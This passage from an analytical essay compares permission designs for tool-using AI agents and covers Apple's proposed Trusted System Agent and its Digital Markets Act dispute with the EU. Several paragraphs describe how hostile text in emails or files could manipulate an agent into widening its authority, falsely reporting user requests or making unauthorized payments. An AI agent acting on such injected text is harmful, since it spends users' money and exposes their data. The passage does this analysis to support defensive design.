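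Only 6% of the updates were additions, so a user would see far fewer prompts than if every call needed approval. But someone reviewing policies in an experiment probably pays more attention than a traveller at an airport whose flight has just changed.

Progent can also grant too little, as the *AGENTCAP* tests showed, and the trip illustrates why. A policy written before anything has read the airline's email can't include the new departure time or the amount of the fee. It must either start broad enough to cover many possibilities or be expanded later because of text that an outsider wrote. If it is expanded, the approver has to tell honest additions from hostile ones.

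*Authority Is Not a String* limits how far such additions can go. In its design for coding agents, a model predicts what the task will need before it reads any of the project's files, and ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task. If the agent passes work to other agents, their authority must stay within that ceiling. Hostile text in the files therefore can't raise the ceiling, but the model's prediction may still be wrong.

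*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about PAuth, which derives permissions from parts of the user's request. Those parts can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may include requests that go beyond what the user intended. The paper recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

### Apple's Trusted System Agent

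In its May 2026 response to the draft Android measures, Apple proposed that the operating system interpret requests from outside assistants through an "AI-native trusted OS agent." An outside assistant would send its requests to this agent instead of accessing personal data or operating applications directly. The agent would carry out authorized operations and protect users from malicious or accidental harm. Apple argued that suppliers could then compete on the quality of their AI rather than on privileged access to the system.

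The idea soon became part of a dispute over Apple's own products. On 8 June, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, but said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) calls the proposed intermediary the Trusted System Agent and says it would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. According to Apple, it offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while rolling out the intermediary over 18 months, and the European Commission rejected this and all its other proposals. Siri AI was still due to reach EU users on Macs and Vision headsets.

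The European Commission disputes this account. It says in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that nothing in the Digital Markets Act prohibits the launch and that Apple itself chose to withhold Siri AI. It says Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply with the law "beyond asking for an exemption from the law of 18+ months". The Commission considers such an exemption illegal and says it might have strengthened Apple's position in a new market before rivals could compete.

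Apple and the Commission may be describing the same plan. If Siri AI had launched immediately while rivals waited up to 18 months for equivalent access, Apple could call this a gradual rollout and the Commission could call it an exemption. The Commission's objection to the waiting period is strong because Article 6(7) requires equal access. That objection leaves open whether the finished intermediary would have complied.

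Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that Siri AI was still blocked on EU iPhones afterwards. The two sides still gave conflicting accounts in mid-August, when Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, examined which of them was responsible for the delay. The Commission says it will keep talking to Apple, and Apple gave no release date in its June announcement. The July decision on Android doesn't resolve the matter, because it binds only Google.

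Apple has published very little about the agent's design. The introduction to its May response has one paragraph on the agent, and the June announcement has one sentence. Apple doesn't explain in either passage how the agent decides what to allow, what data it returns to an assistant, or whether Siri AI would have to use it. The term "AI-native" suggests that at least part of the agent is learned, but Apple doesn't specify which part.

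### The mediator's own authority

With such a mediator, an outside assistant might hold only one reference, to the mediator, which would hold references to Mail, Calendar and Bank. The permission list would look much safer, but the assistant's authority would include whatever it could get the mediator to do. If a learned model set the mediator's limits, the provable bound on that authority would include everything the mediator can reach, so all nine source-outlet pairs of the standing assistant would return.

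The mediator would also be a deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Apple describes the connection as a "natural agent-to-agent interface". If that means an assistant can ask for "the hotel booking" in ordinary language, its request names an object but carries no right to use it. The mediator must then work out which booking the assistant means and whether the user wants it changed.

Apple says the operating system must keep actions within "actual expressed user intent". To check this, the mediator would need to receive the user's words directly from the microphone or keyboard. If it relied on the assistant to pass them on, a manipulated assistant could report a request the user never made. Even the user's exact words might not be enough, because "Sort out my trip" doesn't show whether the user agreed to pay €40.

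A mediator could still protect users much better than broad direct access would. It could search the mailbox on the phone and return only the new departure time, so the assistant's supplier would receive far less data. This would help with requests that a powerbox handles badly, because the user wouldn't have to find the right email first. Apple also notes that the operating system can exclude sensitive screens from capture.

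Despite these benefits, a shared mediator would concentrate power. A flaw in it could affect every assistant that uses it, and any memory it kept between requests could carry one supplier's data to another. The mediator would also belong to Apple, a competitor, and would have access to what users asked rival assistants to do and choose which emails were relevant to each request. If a request failed, the rival might not know whether the mediator had protected the user, made a mistake or favoured Siri AI. Making Siri AI use the same mediator would reduce suspicion of favouritism and limit the damage from mistakes by Apple's own model.

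The mediator would be easier to trust if its learned part could only propose references. For the trip, it might propose a reader for the airline's email, a facet for changing one hotel booking, and a payment facet with a fixed payee and a €50 cap. Ordinary code would check each proposal against fixed rules, ask the user about the payment, and then issue the references. Hostile text could still make the model propose the wrong booking, but it couldn't make the phone pay a stranger unless the rules allowed that payee and the user approved the payment.

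### Checking authority at the moment of effect

In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)*, Das (2026) proposes a "middle solution" to the dispute between Apple and the Commission. An assistant can propose an action, but the action has no effect until protected software has checked who is asking, what the action will access or change, where any data will go, and whether the user has authorized it. The software then creates a permission for that one action. Immediately before the action takes effect, a second check confirms that nothing has changed and that the permission is still valid and unused.

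The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard itself. Das submitted it as an individual, no working group has adopted it, and it expires on 9 March 2027. Das has published a working demonstration that runs only in a virtual test environment.

A second check when an action takes effect would prevent some mistakes. If the airline raised its fee after the user had approved €40, this check could stop the payment. But it can only compare the action with the earlier authorization. If a model had wrongly taken "Sort out my trip" as consent to the original fee, the payment would match that authorization and pass both checks.
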